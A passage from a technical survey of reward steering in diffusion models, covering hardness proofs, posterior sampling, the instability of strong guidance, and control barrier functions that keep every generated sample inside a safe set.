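2. combines the planes into $G=1+\log\sum_i e^{\text{plane}_i}$, which is never below $f$ and exceeds it by at most $1+\log m$,
3. samples from the tilt by $G$, which is a mixture of $m$ linear tilts, and
4. accepts the sample with probability $e^{f-G}$ or tries again.

The last step takes at most $em$ attempts on average. The grid has up to $(1+4\Lambda R)^k$ points, where $R$ bounds the length of $Ax$. With $\Lambda R=5$, that is 21 points for one direction, about 4 million for five and $1.7\times10^{13}$ for ten. Stronger steering also requires a larger grid, since $\Lambda$ is proportional to $\beta$. Doubling $\beta$ in the five-direction case multiplies the number of points by 28.

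Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Moitra and colleagues show that an efficient sampler for all positive quadratic rewards in many directions would solve MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The number of these links is such a reward because it can be written as a sum of squares, one per link. MAX-CUT is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem whose answers are quick to check.

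### A reward that encodes a puzzle

The mixture method cannot handle a reward that curves downward, because the logarithm of a positive mixture of exponentials is always convex. Moitra and colleagues prove that the difficulty extends beyond this method, using another NP-hard problem called PARTITION. This is the problem of deciding whether given whole numbers $w_1,\dots,w_d$ can be split into two groups with equal sums, or equivalently, whether there is a vector $x$ of plus and minus ones with $w\cdot x=0$.

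Let the base model choose each of the $d$ signs by a fair coin flip. Its score is easy to compute, because the coordinates are independent and the predicted clean value of each is $\tanh(a_tx_i/c_t^2)$. Then steer with

$$\beta r(x)=-(d+5)(w\cdot x)^2,$$

which depends on $x$ only through the single number $w\cdot x$.

With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, two of the 16 sign choices solve the puzzle. One sets $1+4$ against $2+3$, and the other reverses the signs. Both have a reward of zero and so a weight of 1. The four next-closest choices have $w\cdot x=\pm2$ and a weight of $e^{-9\times4}\approx2\times10^{-16}$ each. The base model finds a solution 12.5% of the time, and the steered model practically always does.

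The argument works for any $d\ge2$. Solutions come in pairs, so if any exist, their total weight is at least 2. Every other choice of signs has $|w\cdot x|\ge1$, so together they weigh at most $2^de^{-(d+5)}$, which is below 0.01. The tilted distribution therefore puts at least 99.5% of its probability on solutions. The proof allows the sampler a root-mean-square error of 1/4, since rounding each coordinate to the nearest sign still gives a solution about 93% of the time. If no solution exists, computing $w\cdot x$ shows that the sampler's answer is wrong.

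An efficient sampler for all such rewards would therefore be an efficient randomized algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. Conditioning a language model on a property of the finished text is hard for a similar reason.

The proof has an important limitation in that it does not rule out a sampler whose running time is polynomial in the magnitude of the coefficients. PARTITION is hard only when the numbers are exponentially large, and dynamic programming solves it quickly when they are small. With 100 numbers of 30 digits each, the largest coefficient in the quadratic form exceeds $10^{60}$. Moitra and colleagues think such a sampler is unlikely to exist but leave the question open. The MAX-CUT result does not have this limitation because its coefficients are moderate.

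### Moving samples instead of reweighting them

The hardness depends on using KL divergence to measure closeness to the base model. Moitra and colleagues also study the squared Wasserstein distance $W^2(q,p)$, the least average squared distance that samples must travel to turn $p$ into $q$. The goal is then to maximise

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\gamma\,W^2(q,p),$$

where $\gamma$ is the price of distance. The solution takes each base sample $y$ and moves it to the point $x$ that maximises $\beta r(x)-\gamma\|x-y\|^2$.

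In their example, the base distribution has two equal clusters, centred at $-2$ and 2, each with standard deviation 0.7. The reward is $-0.15(x-2)^2$, and $\beta=1$. With $\gamma=0.15$, every sample moves halfway to the reward's peak, from $y$ to $1+y/2$. The table compares the results.

| | Base | Reweighted (KL) | Moved (Wasserstein) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left cluster: centre | −2 | −1.49 | 0 |
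| Left cluster: share | 50% | 11% | 50% |
| Right cluster: centre | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation within clusters | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Mean reward | −1.27 | −0.26 | −0.32 |
| Outputs within 0.35 of zero | 0.9% | 0.9% | 34% |

The two methods raise the reward by similar amounts but give very different outputs. Reweighting mostly removes the left cluster, while moving keeps all of its samples but shifts them into the gap between the clusters, where the base model rarely produces anything. If the clusters were two kinds of picture, many of the moved samples would look like neither kind.

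When the reward is concave, the function to maximise for each sample has a single peak that standard optimisation finds quickly. The PARTITION reward becomes easy too. It was hard because the equation had to be satisfied by an output that the base model could produce, and the transport penalty drops that requirement. With $\gamma=1$ and the numbers 1 to 4, the sample $(1,1,1,1)$ moves to about $(0.67,\,0.34,\,0.00,\,-0.33)$. This reduces $w\cdot x$ from 10 to 0.04 but does not solve the puzzle, since the entries are no longer plus or minus one.

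Convex rewards, in contrast, can be hard to steer towards under the Wasserstein distance, as a reduction from MAX-CUT again shows. Rewards that depend on only a few directions are tractable whatever their curvature, because a program can search a grid over those directions.

### Reconstructing images from measurements

Researchers first found these barriers in posterior sampling, where the task is to draw plausible originals $x$ given a noisy linear measurement $y=Ax+\text{noise}$, such as when filling in a missing part of a photograph. The reward is $-\|y-Ax\|^2/(2\tau^2)$, where $\tau$ is the noise level, so it curves downward in as many directions as there are independent measurements.

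In *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) build a hard case from a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Each output of their base model contains a random string and the function's value on it. Such pairs are easy to generate, but when a measurement reveals only the value, the sampler must recover the string. To keep the score easy to compute at every noise level, they encode each bit of the value in the offset of a row of closely spaced points. Heavy noise hides the offset completely, and under light noise the nearest point is easy to identify.

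If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, then posterior sampling also takes exponential time in the worst case, and no general method can improve much on rejection sampling. This limit applies to particle methods too, because they would need exponentially many particles. The construction behind this result uses many measurements but only moderate coefficients, so it does not have the gap found in the PARTITION proof.

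*Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport* (Bruna and Han, 2024) gives a simpler proof based on Ising models, which are quadratic tilts of random signs. It also shows that replacing the signs with narrow Gaussian clusters does not remove the difficulty.

Some downward-curving rewards are still easy to steer towards. Suppose the reward favours outputs close to a reference image $x_0$ in every pixel, with $\beta r(x)=-\|x-x_0\|^2/(2\tau^2)$. If the unguided memoryless sampler starts from $a_tx_0$ at the time when $c_t/a_t=\tau$, its outputs follow the tilted distribution exactly, because the reward has the same form as the log-density of the diffusion noise. Bruna and Han extend this idea to measurements that are more precise in some directions than in others. Their method leaves a second sampling problem at a higher noise level. This problem is provably easy if its target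 distribution is strongly log-concave, which roughly means that it has a single, well-rounded peak.

Other positive results restrict the base distribution. Xun, Gupta and Price (2025), in *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, prove that posterior sampling can be done in polynomial time if the base distribution is log-concave. If the distribution is only nearly log-concave around typical outputs, polynomial time still suffices given a rough first estimate of the answer. Such an estimate would also make a simplified version of the one-way-function example tractable, since it would identify the hidden string. They call the hard distribution "adversarial, bizarre" and suggest that the only difficulty may be finding the right region.

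A base distribution with many clusters can sometimes be steered efficiently too. In *Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery*, Lee, Xu and Chi (2026) study signals in which most entries are zero. They prove that, for several common types of measurement, a simple guided sampler produces approximately correct posterior samples in polynomial time, even with an imperfect score. Their bound on the number of steps grows with the sixth power of the signal's length, so it does not guarantee a fast sampler in practice.

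Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (Parulekar, Rout and colleagues, 2025) proves that its samples are close in KL divergence to the target for a slightly noisier base distribution. They are guaranteed to be close to the true target only in Fisher divergence, which compares scores. The score inside a cluster hardly depends on how much probability the cluster holds, so if safe and unsafe pictures form separate clusters, a sampler can have a low Fisher divergence and still produce far too many unsafe pictures.

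### Safety scores

Even for the simplest safety classifier, whether steering is tractable depends on how a developer turns the classifier's output into a reward. Suppose the classifier's log-odds that an output $x$ is safe are a linear function $u(x)$.

| Reward | Shape in $u$ | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, $u$ | Linear | Efficient |
| $-\log\Pr(\text{unsafe})=\log(1+e^u)$ | Convex | Efficient |
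| $\log\Pr(\text{safe})=-\log(1+e^{-u})$ | Concave | Neither theorem applies |
| Closeness to a set value, $-(u-u_0)^2$ | Concave | Hard in the worst case |

The reward in the second row is especially easy to steer towards, because at $\beta=1$ the target is proportional to $p(x)+p(x)e^{u(x)}$, a mixture of the base distribution and one linear tilt. However, this reward is the log-probability penalty discussed earlier with its sign reversed, so it draws needless distinctions between clean images. The reward in the third row is more sensible, but its curvature is less convenient. The PARTITION proof does not show that this reward is hard to steer towards, because the proof relies on a narrow target that outputs can miss on either side. A strong linear tilt can at least raise a one-sided score, although it pushes safe outputs further than necessary.

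The fourth row covers goals such as keeping a measured property at a prescribed level. Requiring an output to pass many separate checks also involves many directions. Deep safety classifiers are generally neither convex nor concave and depend on many directions, so none of the efficient methods cover them.

The worst-case proofs matter less for safety than they seem to, because the number of draws that rejection sampling needs depends only on how often the base model is safe, however complicated the classifier is. For a soft reward, the average number of draws is at most $e^D$, where $D$ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of $\beta r$. With $D=5$, that is 148. The proofs therefore rely on desired outputs being astronomically rare, while the 1.7% safe rate used earlier as a severe case means about 59 draws. For most safety problems, the practical question is whether steering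 reduces the compute needed for rejection sampling by a factor of a few dozen, which the distinction between polynomial and exponential time does not answer.

Worst-case proofs also do not predict how samplers behave on photographs. Jiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM*, propose a sampler that converges to the correct posterior as its steps become finer. On instances like those of Gupta and colleagues, it would need more than polynomially many steps to get close to that posterior. Yet it scored best on at least two of four quality measures in every image restoration task tested.

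Natural images can still be difficult. Karan and colleagues note that existing methods restore photographs of faces very well. On more varied photographs, the same methods fail visibly once the missing square spans more than about half the image's width and height. The restored images agree with the remaining pixels, so the reward is high, but they do not look real.

Conversely, a proof of efficiency may not carry over to a trained network. The linear and convex results assume exact scores, and Moitra and colleagues leave the effect of errors open. As with trained safety predictors, steering can evaluate the network at states that were rare in training. For example, with a base distribution $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and a linear tilt with $v=2$, the exact formula at $t=0.1$ evaluates the score 16.2 units from the current state. The noisy training data at that time have a standard deviation of only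 0.91, so the network has to supply an accurate score about 18 standard deviations from the current state, far outside its training data.

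## Why strong guidance becomes unstable

Even an exact guidance term can produce bad samples, because the sampler solves its equation in finite steps. Stronger guidance makes the true process settle toward the goal faster, but in the simulated process it can carry a sample past the goal and, if the step is long enough, leave it further away than it started.

### Overshooting in a linear example

Suppose the drift is $-a(x-m)$, which pulls the state toward $m$ at rate $a$. Without noise, the true distance to $m$ decays as $e^{-at}$. An Euler step of length $\Delta$ gives instead

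$$x_{t+\Delta}-m=(1-a\Delta)(x_t-m).$$

The state's distance from $m$ grows with each step once $a\Delta$ exceeds 2. At $a\Delta=0.5$, each step halves the distance. At 1.5, each step carries the state past $m$ but still halves the distance. At 2.5, the state also jumps past $m$, but each step multiplies the distance by 1.5, so it grows 58-fold after ten steps.

With noise, numerical error becomes a problem at smaller values of $a\Delta$. The true process settles at variance $\sigma^2/(2a)$, but the Euler–Maruyama rule multiplies this variance by $1/(1-a\Delta/2)$, which is 2 at $a\Delta=1$ and 10 at $a\Delta=1.8$. In this example, numerical error spreads samples out, whereas the biases described earlier mostly concentrate them.

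An equation is stiff when some directions need much shorter steps than others. With 50 equal steps, a direction with $a=1$ is easy, but one with $a=200$ has $a\Delta=4$, and its error triples at every step. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size for the whole image. Heun's method, which averages the drift at the two ends of a trial Euler step, is more accurate when steps are short, but in this example it also becomes unstable when $a\Delta$ exceeds 2.

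### Where guidance is steep

Stiffness depends on how sharply the push varies across states, not on its size. In the linear Gaussian example, the push was the same in every state, so increasing the reward strength could not make the guidance stiff.

Peng and Ma (2026), in *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching*, calculate the slope for a deterministic sampler. Raising the guidance scale from 1 to $w$ adds

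$$(w-1)\,\frac{t}{(1-t)^3}\,\big(C_y-C\big)$$

to the slope of the drift, where $C_y$ and $C$ are the covariances of the finished sample given the current state, with and without the condition $y$. For smooth distributions the gap between them closes quickly. In Bradley and Nakkiran's Gaussian example, a sampler with 50 equal steps reaches the limit of 2 only at a scale of about 145, so the lost variance at $w=3$ was not a numerical error.

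The result is very different when the condition fixes some feature exactly, as a greyscale condition fixes the difference between red and green at zero. In that direction $C_y=0$, and near the end the total pull is about $w/(1-t)$. With $k$ equal steps left, this makes $a\Delta$ about $w/k$. At $w=7$, the last three steps multiply the size of any existing error by about 4/3, 5/2 and 6, for a total factor of about 20. Halving every step does not prevent this growth, because the last three shorter steps have the same factors. To prevent it, the steps must shrink along with the remaining time or the guidance must fade.

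Real models show a similar pattern. *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (Esmati, Hyung and colleagues, 2026) measured the divergence of the guidance term (the sum of its slopes over all directions) and found that it stayed small for most of sampling, then rose sharply in the last few steps. The paper also proves that the divergence grows without limit if the total covariance gap closes more slowly than the cube of the remaining noise level.

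Guidance toward a hard safe set works poorly near the set's boundary. For example, if the base process is plain Brownian motion and all values below zero are unsafe, a state might be three noise standard deviations ($3\sigma\sqrt\Delta$) below zero with one step left. Its probability $h$ of ending safe is only 0.13%, so the push $\nabla h/h$ is large. Exact guidance moves the expected final state to 0.28 standard deviations above zero, but this doesn't guarantee safety in a finite step, because noise carries the state back below zero 39% of the time. Scaling the guidance by $w=10$ moves the expected final state to 30 standard deviations above zero, much deeper into the safe set than necessary.

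### What this does to outputs

Peng and Ma generated images for 5,000 photo captions with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using only 10 solver evaluations per image.

| Guidance scale $w$ | Fréchet inception distance | ImageReward | Colour saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26.9 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 29.2 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 31.4 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 40.8 | −0.03 | 0.56 |

Moderate guidance improves the preference score, and strong guidance ruins it. The images become oversaturated, and their compositions grow more alike.

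These symptoms could come from numerical error or from bias in the guided equation itself, such as the over-concentration of plug-in guidance, which remains even as the step size goes to zero. The sampler may also be working correctly toward an extreme target. For example, with a brightness reward and a very large $\beta$, an exact sampler will produce white images.

Changing the number of steps helps separate numerical error from bias. In Peng and Ma's ImageNet experiments, going from 20 to 50 evaluations lowered the Fréchet inception distance from 3.58 to 2.39 at $w=1.5$. The distance barely changed at $w=2$ (3.58 to 3.62) and rose from 6.22 to 6.52 at $w=2.5$. Numerical error probably dominated at the lowest scale and bias at the highest, although Peng and Ma caution that such scores do not prove the cause.

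They also show how bias can reduce diversity. In a mixture of eight clusters arranged in a circle, they conditioned on three neighbouring clusters of equal weight. At $w=1$ each received about a third of the samples, but at $w=3$ the middle one received 69%. The middle cluster has accepted clusters on both sides, so the implicit classifier is most confident about samples from it. Guidance toward "safe" could similarly favour typical safe outputs over unusual ones.

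Guidance can also fail at the start of sampling, when the conditional and unconditional predictions are furthest apart. *MAMBO-G* (2025) reports that the guidance updates at this stage grow with the number of dimensions a model works in, and that in large models they cause saturated colours and incoherent structure.

### How fast control energy grows

In the workshop paper *When Guidance Breaks*, Roy and Roy explain the instability through Schrödinger bridges. A Schrödinger bridge is the process that stays closest to a given random process while moving between two prescribed distributions. Roy and Roy argue that the control energy, another name for the control cost, grows rapidly with the guidance scale, and that this growth makes the sampler ill-conditioned when noise and step size are finite. Their abstract gives no growth rate, and the rate depends on the kind of guidance.

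Doubling $\beta$ quadruples the cost of an exact linear tilt of a Gaussian, whereas the cost of exact guidance toward a hard safe set is fixed. For scaled classifier or classifier-free guidance, Azangulov, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Guidance via Stochastic Optimal Control*, prove a limit that is linear in the scale. Let $g=\nabla\log p_t(y\mid x)$. Along guided paths of the memoryless sampler, the expected log-probability of the class rises at the rate

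$$\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}(2w-1)\,\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2,$$

while the control cost, with the conditional model as the base, accumulates at the rate

$$\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}(w-1)^2\,\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2.$$

A log-probability cannot rise above zero, so the total rise is at most $\log(1/p(y))$, where $p(y)$ is the share of the class in the base distribution. Dividing one rate by the other gives

$$\text{control cost}\le\frac{(w-1)^2}{2w-1}\,\log\frac{1}{p(y)}.$$

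For a class that makes up one output in 1,000, this limit is 5.5 nats at $w=3$ and 19 nats at $w=7$. The derivation assumes exact scores and continuous time, so a sampler whose measured average control cost exceeds the limit must have inaccurate scores or steps that are too large.

Azangulov and colleagues use the bound to prove that guidance of any bounded strength above 1 never takes the finished sample outside the set of outputs that the conditional distribution can produce, provided that set is bounded. Broken images from a stochastic guided sampler must therefore come from errors in the learned score or from using a finite number of steps. The theorem does not rule out the sampler concentrating on a tiny part of the set of possible outputs.

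### Adapting the guidance strength

The simplest remedy is to weaken guidance where it does damage. Esmati and colleagues multiply its strength by $(1-t)^4$, but don't let it fall below a minimum. In their ablation, adding this schedule to another correction lowered the Fréchet inception distance from 31.4 to 29.3. *GuidedWAM* (2026), which steers a driving model, tapers guidance at the start and end of sampling and runs the last steps without it.

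Other rules adjust the guidance to the current sample. *Manifold-Optimal Guidance* (2026) keeps the guidance in fixed proportion to the base score. Roy and Roy divide the guidance by the local size of the gradient, which raised a measure of perceptual diversity from 0.28 under fixed strong guidance to 0.56. This scaling carries a risk, however, because pushes of equal size met the constraint less often in Jaiswal and Farooque's experiments.

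Peng and Ma lower the guidance scale when the full scale would make the predicted finished sample more than 5% or 10% longer, as a vector, than the conditional model's prediction. At $w=9$ on Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cap reduced the Fréchet inception distance from 40.8 to 25.6 and raised ImageReward from −0.03 to 0.83. On ImageNet at $w=2.5$ with 50 evaluations, it reduced the distance from 6.52 to 4.11, which is still worse than plain guidance at $w=1.5$. The cap depends on the coordinates in which the model represents images and guarantees nothing about the final distribution.

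Azangulov and colleagues treat the choice of strength as an optimal control problem. The direction of guidance stays fixed, and the control is the scale $w$, which may depend on the time, the state and the class. The objective is the expected log-probability of the class minus $\alpha$ times the path KL from the conditional model. By the two rates above, this equals a constant plus

$$\mathbb{E}\int_0^1\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\big[2w-1-\alpha(w-1)^2\big]\|g\|^2\,dt.$$

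Maximising the bracket alone gives a constant scale, $w=1+1/\alpha$. But a push now also changes the gradients that the sample will meet later. With $V$ as the best achievable value of the remaining integral, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation gives

$$w^*=1+\frac1\alpha\left(1+\frac{g\cdot\nabla V}{\|g\|^2}\right).$$

In a two-dimensional mixture of four Gaussians, the solution varied with both time and position. Solving the equation on a grid is impossible for images, so Azangulov and colleagues differentiated the objective through the sampler to train a guidance scale that depends only on time.

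On ImageNet, with a small model and $\alpha=10$, replacing the constant scale $1+1/\alpha$ with the trained schedule raised an external classifier's confidence only from 0.817 to 0.821 and worsened the Fréchet inception distance from 4.14 to 4.86. At $\alpha=2.5$, confidence rose by 0.001 and the distance worsened from 8.45 to 10.01. Azangulov and colleagues did not train a scale that also depends on the state, because the gradients of the score network were unstable. Their objective limits drift from the conditional model, but it contains no step size and so does not prevent overshooting.

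### Guidance as feedback

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CFG-Ctrl*, treat the difference between the conditional and unconditional velocities,

$$e=v(x,t\mid y)-v(x,t),$$

as an error signal that should shrink to zero during sampling. Ordinary classifier-free guidance adds $we$ to the unconditional velocity, which engineers call proportional control. Their alternative is sliding-mode control. It defines $\zeta=\dot e+\nu e$, which is zero when the error is decaying at the chosen rate $\nu$, and replaces $e$ by

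$$e-k\,\mathrm{sign}(\zeta).$$

The sign applies to each coordinate separately. The correction has a fixed size $k$ and reverses whenever $\zeta$ changes sign.

The stability proof shows that $\tfrac12\|\zeta\|^2$ keeps falling until it reaches zero in finite time. It assumes that the dynamics other than the switching term are bounded by some $\delta$ within a region of states and times. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that gradients may diverge at the ends of sampling, where guidance tends to be steepest.

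The proof also makes an assumption that is much harder to satisfy. The switching term acts through $w$ times the slope matrix of $e$, and this product must differ from $w$ times the identity matrix by less than $w/\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. The slope matrix must therefore be within $1/\sqrt D$ of the identity, however large $w$ is. For Stable Diffusion 2, which has roughly 16,000 dimensions according to *MAMBO-G*, the tolerance is 0.008. Peng and Ma's formula even gives the slope the opposite sign wherever the condition narrows the range of possible outputs. The theorem therefore has little relevance to real image models.

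Finite steps add a limit on $k$. Wang and colleagues derive a heuristic range,

$$\frac{\delta}{w}<k<\frac{2\|\zeta\|}{w\Delta}.$$

The upper limit on $k$ shrinks as $\zeta$ approaches zero, so a constant $k$ eventually exceeds it. The sampler can then chatter, jumping back and forth across $\zeta=0$.

The method still gave modest improvements on 5,000 image captions, lowering the Fréchet inception distance from 21.4 to 20.0 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 27.3 to 26.4 on Flux, and from 35.4 to 33.4 on Qwen-Image. Qwen-Image scored 24.9 without guidance, so neither rule brought its images closer to real photographs.

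Stability in this sense does not imply a safe output. When $e$ is zero, the model would continue the same way with or without the prompt. If the prompt describes a violent picture, the feedback law can converge to one just as smoothly.

### Correcting the solver

Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Error as Signal*, leave the guidance alone and correct the numerical error. They measure stiffness as the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the drift's slope matrix. Computing it directly would take many extra network evaluations, but Heun's method already produces two estimates of the next state, $x_E$ from the trial Euler step and $x_H$ from the full step. The ratio

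$$\hat\rho=\frac{\|b(x_H)-b(x_E)\|}{\|x_H-x_E\|}$$

estimates the stiffness at no extra cost, because the solver evaluates the drift $b$ at both points anyway. The estimate is accurate if the two states differ mainly along the stiffest direction. Kong and colleagues show that this tends to happen when stiffness is high, so they apply the correction only when $\hat\rho$ exceeds a threshold.

For a locally linear drift, the error of a Heun step along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is roughly $\Delta(\lambda\Delta)^2/6$ times the drift in that direction. The method estimates the stiffest direction $\hat v$ by scaling $b(x_H)-b(x_E)$ to unit length, and then adds

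$$\Delta\,(c\,\Delta\hat\rho)^2\,(b\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

to the next state, with a tunable constant $c$. Here $\Delta$ is the step in noise level rather than in time. The derivation needs a smooth density and steps short enough for the linear approximation, and a step across the boundary of a hard safe set can violate both conditions.

The table shows the Fréchet inception distance on ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels.

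| Sampler | Steps | Heun | Heun with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 32 | 2.58 | 2.56 |
| No guidance | 16 | 2.79 | 2.68 |
| No guidance | 8 | 7.06 | 4.91 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 32 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 16 | 3.61 | 3.20 |

The gains are largest with few steps, as expected if the method removes numerical error. Too strong a correction makes the results worse. With 32 unguided steps, raising $c$ from 1 to 2.5 worsened the distance from 2.56 to 3.03. A more accurate solver follows the guided equation more closely, so it also reproduces any bias in the guidance term.

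## Barrier functions that enforce a constraint on every sample

Guidance toward a hard safe set makes unsafe outputs rarer but does not exclude them when the sampler takes a finite number of steps. In the previous section's example, fresh noise carried an exactly guided sample back out of the set 39% of the time. Engineers use control barrier functions to keep a robot inside a safe region at every moment, and several groups have built these functions into diffusion samplers so that every output meets the constraint. However, the outputs do not follow the base distribution conditioned on safety.

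### The barrier condition

A barrier function $\phi(x)$ is a differentiable function that is non-negative exactly on the safe set $C$. (Papers usually call it $h$, which here already means the h-function.) For a disc of radius 1, $\phi(x)=1-\|x\|^2$ will do. A state moving with velocity $\dot x$ satisfies the barrier condition if

$$\nabla\phi(x)\cdot\dot x\ge-\alpha\,\phi(x),\qquad\alpha>0.$$

Deep inside the set, $\phi$ may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge not at all, so a state that starts in $C$ never leaves. In steps of length $\Delta$, the condition becomes

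$$\phi(X_{t+\Delta})\ge(1-\alpha\Delta)\,\phi(X_t).$$

If $\alpha\Delta\le1$ and the current value is non-negative, so is the next one.

The argument requires the process to start inside the safe set $C$. A robot usually does, but a diffusion sampler starts from pure noise, which almost never satisfies a constraint on finished images or trajectories. Forcing the noise into $C$ immediately would take a large correction and would give the network inputs unlike those it was trained on.

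Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, relax the constraint at the start and tighten it during sampling. They replace $\phi$ by

$$\tilde\phi(x,t)=\phi(x)+\epsilon_0(1-t),\qquad\epsilon_0=\max(0,-\phi(X_0)).$$

The allowance $\epsilon_0$ starts just large enough for the drawn noise to count as acceptable and shrinks to zero by time 1, so the acceptable region forms a tube that narrows to $C$. If $\tilde\phi$ satisfies the stepwise condition throughout, the finished sample is in $C$. The proof holds for a safe set of any shape and for any allowance that starts large enough, never grows and ends at zero.

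### The smallest correction

At each step the sampler draws its noise and computes the state $\bar x=x+b\Delta+\sigma\sqrt\Delta\,\xi$ that the base model would move to. It then adds a displacement $d$, which corresponds to a control $u=d/(\sigma\Delta)$. The exact barrier condition is generally nonlinear in $d$, so Gadginmath and colleagues replace $\phi$ by its tangent at $x$ and solve

$$\min_d\tfrac12\|d\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla\phi(x)\cdot(\bar x+d-x)\ge\epsilon_0\Delta-\alpha\Delta\,\tilde\phi(x,t).$$

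The left side of the constraint is the predicted rise in $\phi$. The right side is the rise needed to keep up with the tightening tube. This is a quadratic program, meaning a quadratic objective with linear constraints, and with one constraint it has an explicit solution. If the base model's move already suffices, $d=0$. Otherwise, let $s$ be the shortfall in the constraint. Then

$$d=\frac{s}{\|\nabla\phi(x)\|^2}\,\nabla\phi(x).$$

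Suppose the constraint set is the unit disc, the starting noise is $(2,0)$, and sampling takes ten steps with $\alpha=0.5$. Since $\phi(X_0)=-3$, the allowance starts at 3. Halfway through sampling, the allowance is 1.5 and the tube is a disc of radius 1.58. If the state is then $(1.2,\,0.9)$, where $\tilde\phi=0.25$, the next step must raise $\phi$ by $0.3-0.0125=0.2875$. The base model's move, including noise, is $(-0.10,\,0.05)$. The gradient is $(-2.4,\,-1.8)$, so the predicted rise is 0.15 and the shortfall is 0.1375. The correction is $d=(-0.037,\,-0.028)$, and the new state is $(1.063,\,0.923)$.

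The linear prediction puts $\tilde\phi$ at 0.2375, the minimum the proof requires, but its true value is now 0.218 because $\phi$ curves downward. The state is still in the tube but does not meet the theorem's condition. The guarantee holds for the exact program, which the sampler does not solve. Gadginmath and colleagues acknowledge this and give no bound on the accumulated error. The barriers in their image and robot experiments curve downward too, so the error there is always in the direction of violation. Recovery can also be slow. Under the condition with $\alpha=0.5$, a sample outside the tube needs to reduce its violation by only 39% over an entire run.

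### Correcting after the noise draw

A controller that sees only the current state chooses the mean of the next state, and the Gaussian noise added afterwards can push the state outside the safe set whatever mean it chose. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) notes that under unbounded noise such a system eventually leaves the set with probability 1. Safety can therefore be guaranteed only with some probability over a limited number of steps. If each step is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$, then $H$ steps in a row are safe with probability at least $(1-\delta)^H$. At 99.9% per step, this gives 82% over 200 steps. A 99% guarantee over 200 steps requires a failure probability of at most about 1 in 20,000 per step.

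A sampler generates its own noise, so it can choose a correction after drawing the noise and cancel any violation, whereas a robot cannot know the next gust of wind. If the controller meets the exact condition, the sample ends in $C$ for every possible sequence of draws.

### Three experiments

All three experiments used $\alpha=0.5$, a small extra margin in the allowance and, unless noted, a linear barrier schedule. Gadginmath and colleagues observed no violations in any finished sample.

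The first experiment generated trajectories of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. The barrier was a tolerance of 0.001 minus the average squared mismatch between the trajectory and the equations. The starting noise needed an allowance of about 16. Unguided samples had the system's butterfly shape but did not follow its equations. Guided samples tracked the true solution closely, and almost all the control effort came in the first 40% of sampling.

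In the third task, a pretrained policy generated waypoints for a robot arm pushing a T-shaped block, and the constraint limited how sharply the path could bend on average. Over 100 episodes, violations fell from an average of 14 per episode to zero. The mean reward stayed at 0.92, and the time per sample rose from 47 to 63 milliseconds.

Another experiment used a diffusion model that generates images of bedrooms. One constraint required a 50-by-70-pixel patch to match a picture of a window, with a separate barrier for each pixel. A second darkened the lowest third of the image. With the second, projecting the sample onto the constraint at every step produced what looked like a strip of black tape, while the barrier method produced dark furniture.

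For the window, Gadginmath and colleagues compared 500 guided images per schedule with 500 unguided ones, masking the patch to compare only the rest of each picture. They measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID) and the kernel inception distance (KID), a similar measure whose expected value is zero for identical distributions. They also computed the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct images.

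| Allowance | Tightened by halfway | Largest linearisation error | FID | KID | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | | | | | 7.35 |
| Linear | 50% | 7.42 | 47.09 | 0.0101 | 6.62 |
| Exponential, mild | 68% | 10.04 | 47.22 | 0.0103 | 6.64 |
| Exponential, strong | 82% | 5.81 | 47.22 | 0.0104 | 6.66 |
| Cubic | 88% | 22.69 | 47.20 | 0.0104 | 6.65 |

The choice of schedule hardly affects quality, but it is less clear whether guidance itself does. The FID of 47 is high, but 500 images are few for this measure, and without a comparison of two unguided sets we can't tell how much of the 47 is sampling error. The KID is about five standard errors above zero, so the rest of the picture probably did change. Diversity fell by about 10%, which Gadginmath and colleagues attribute to every room having to suit the same window.

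Their explanation of the linearisation errors doesn't fit the formulas. They attribute the cubic schedule's large error to late tightening, but $(1-t)^3$ falls by 88% in the first half of sampling, slightly more than the strong exponential schedule, which has the smallest error. The errors also come from a single starting noise sample, so they are weak evidence for any schedule.

### SafeDiffuser and HardFlow

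*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had introduced barriers to diffusion sampling earlier. Its simplest method imposes the barrier condition from the first step, which makes any violation shrink exponentially. Because exponential decay never reaches zero, the 2025 version of the paper (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets its target slightly inside the safe set.

In path planning, the simple version can also break the path. Once a point is on the safe side of an obstacle, it can't cross to the other side, even if the rest of the path goes there, so points get stuck at the obstacle's edge. One remedy adds a slack variable that lets early steps violate the condition with a penalty. The other subtracts a time-varying term from the barrier, chosen so that the starting noise is acceptable and the true constraint applies at the end.

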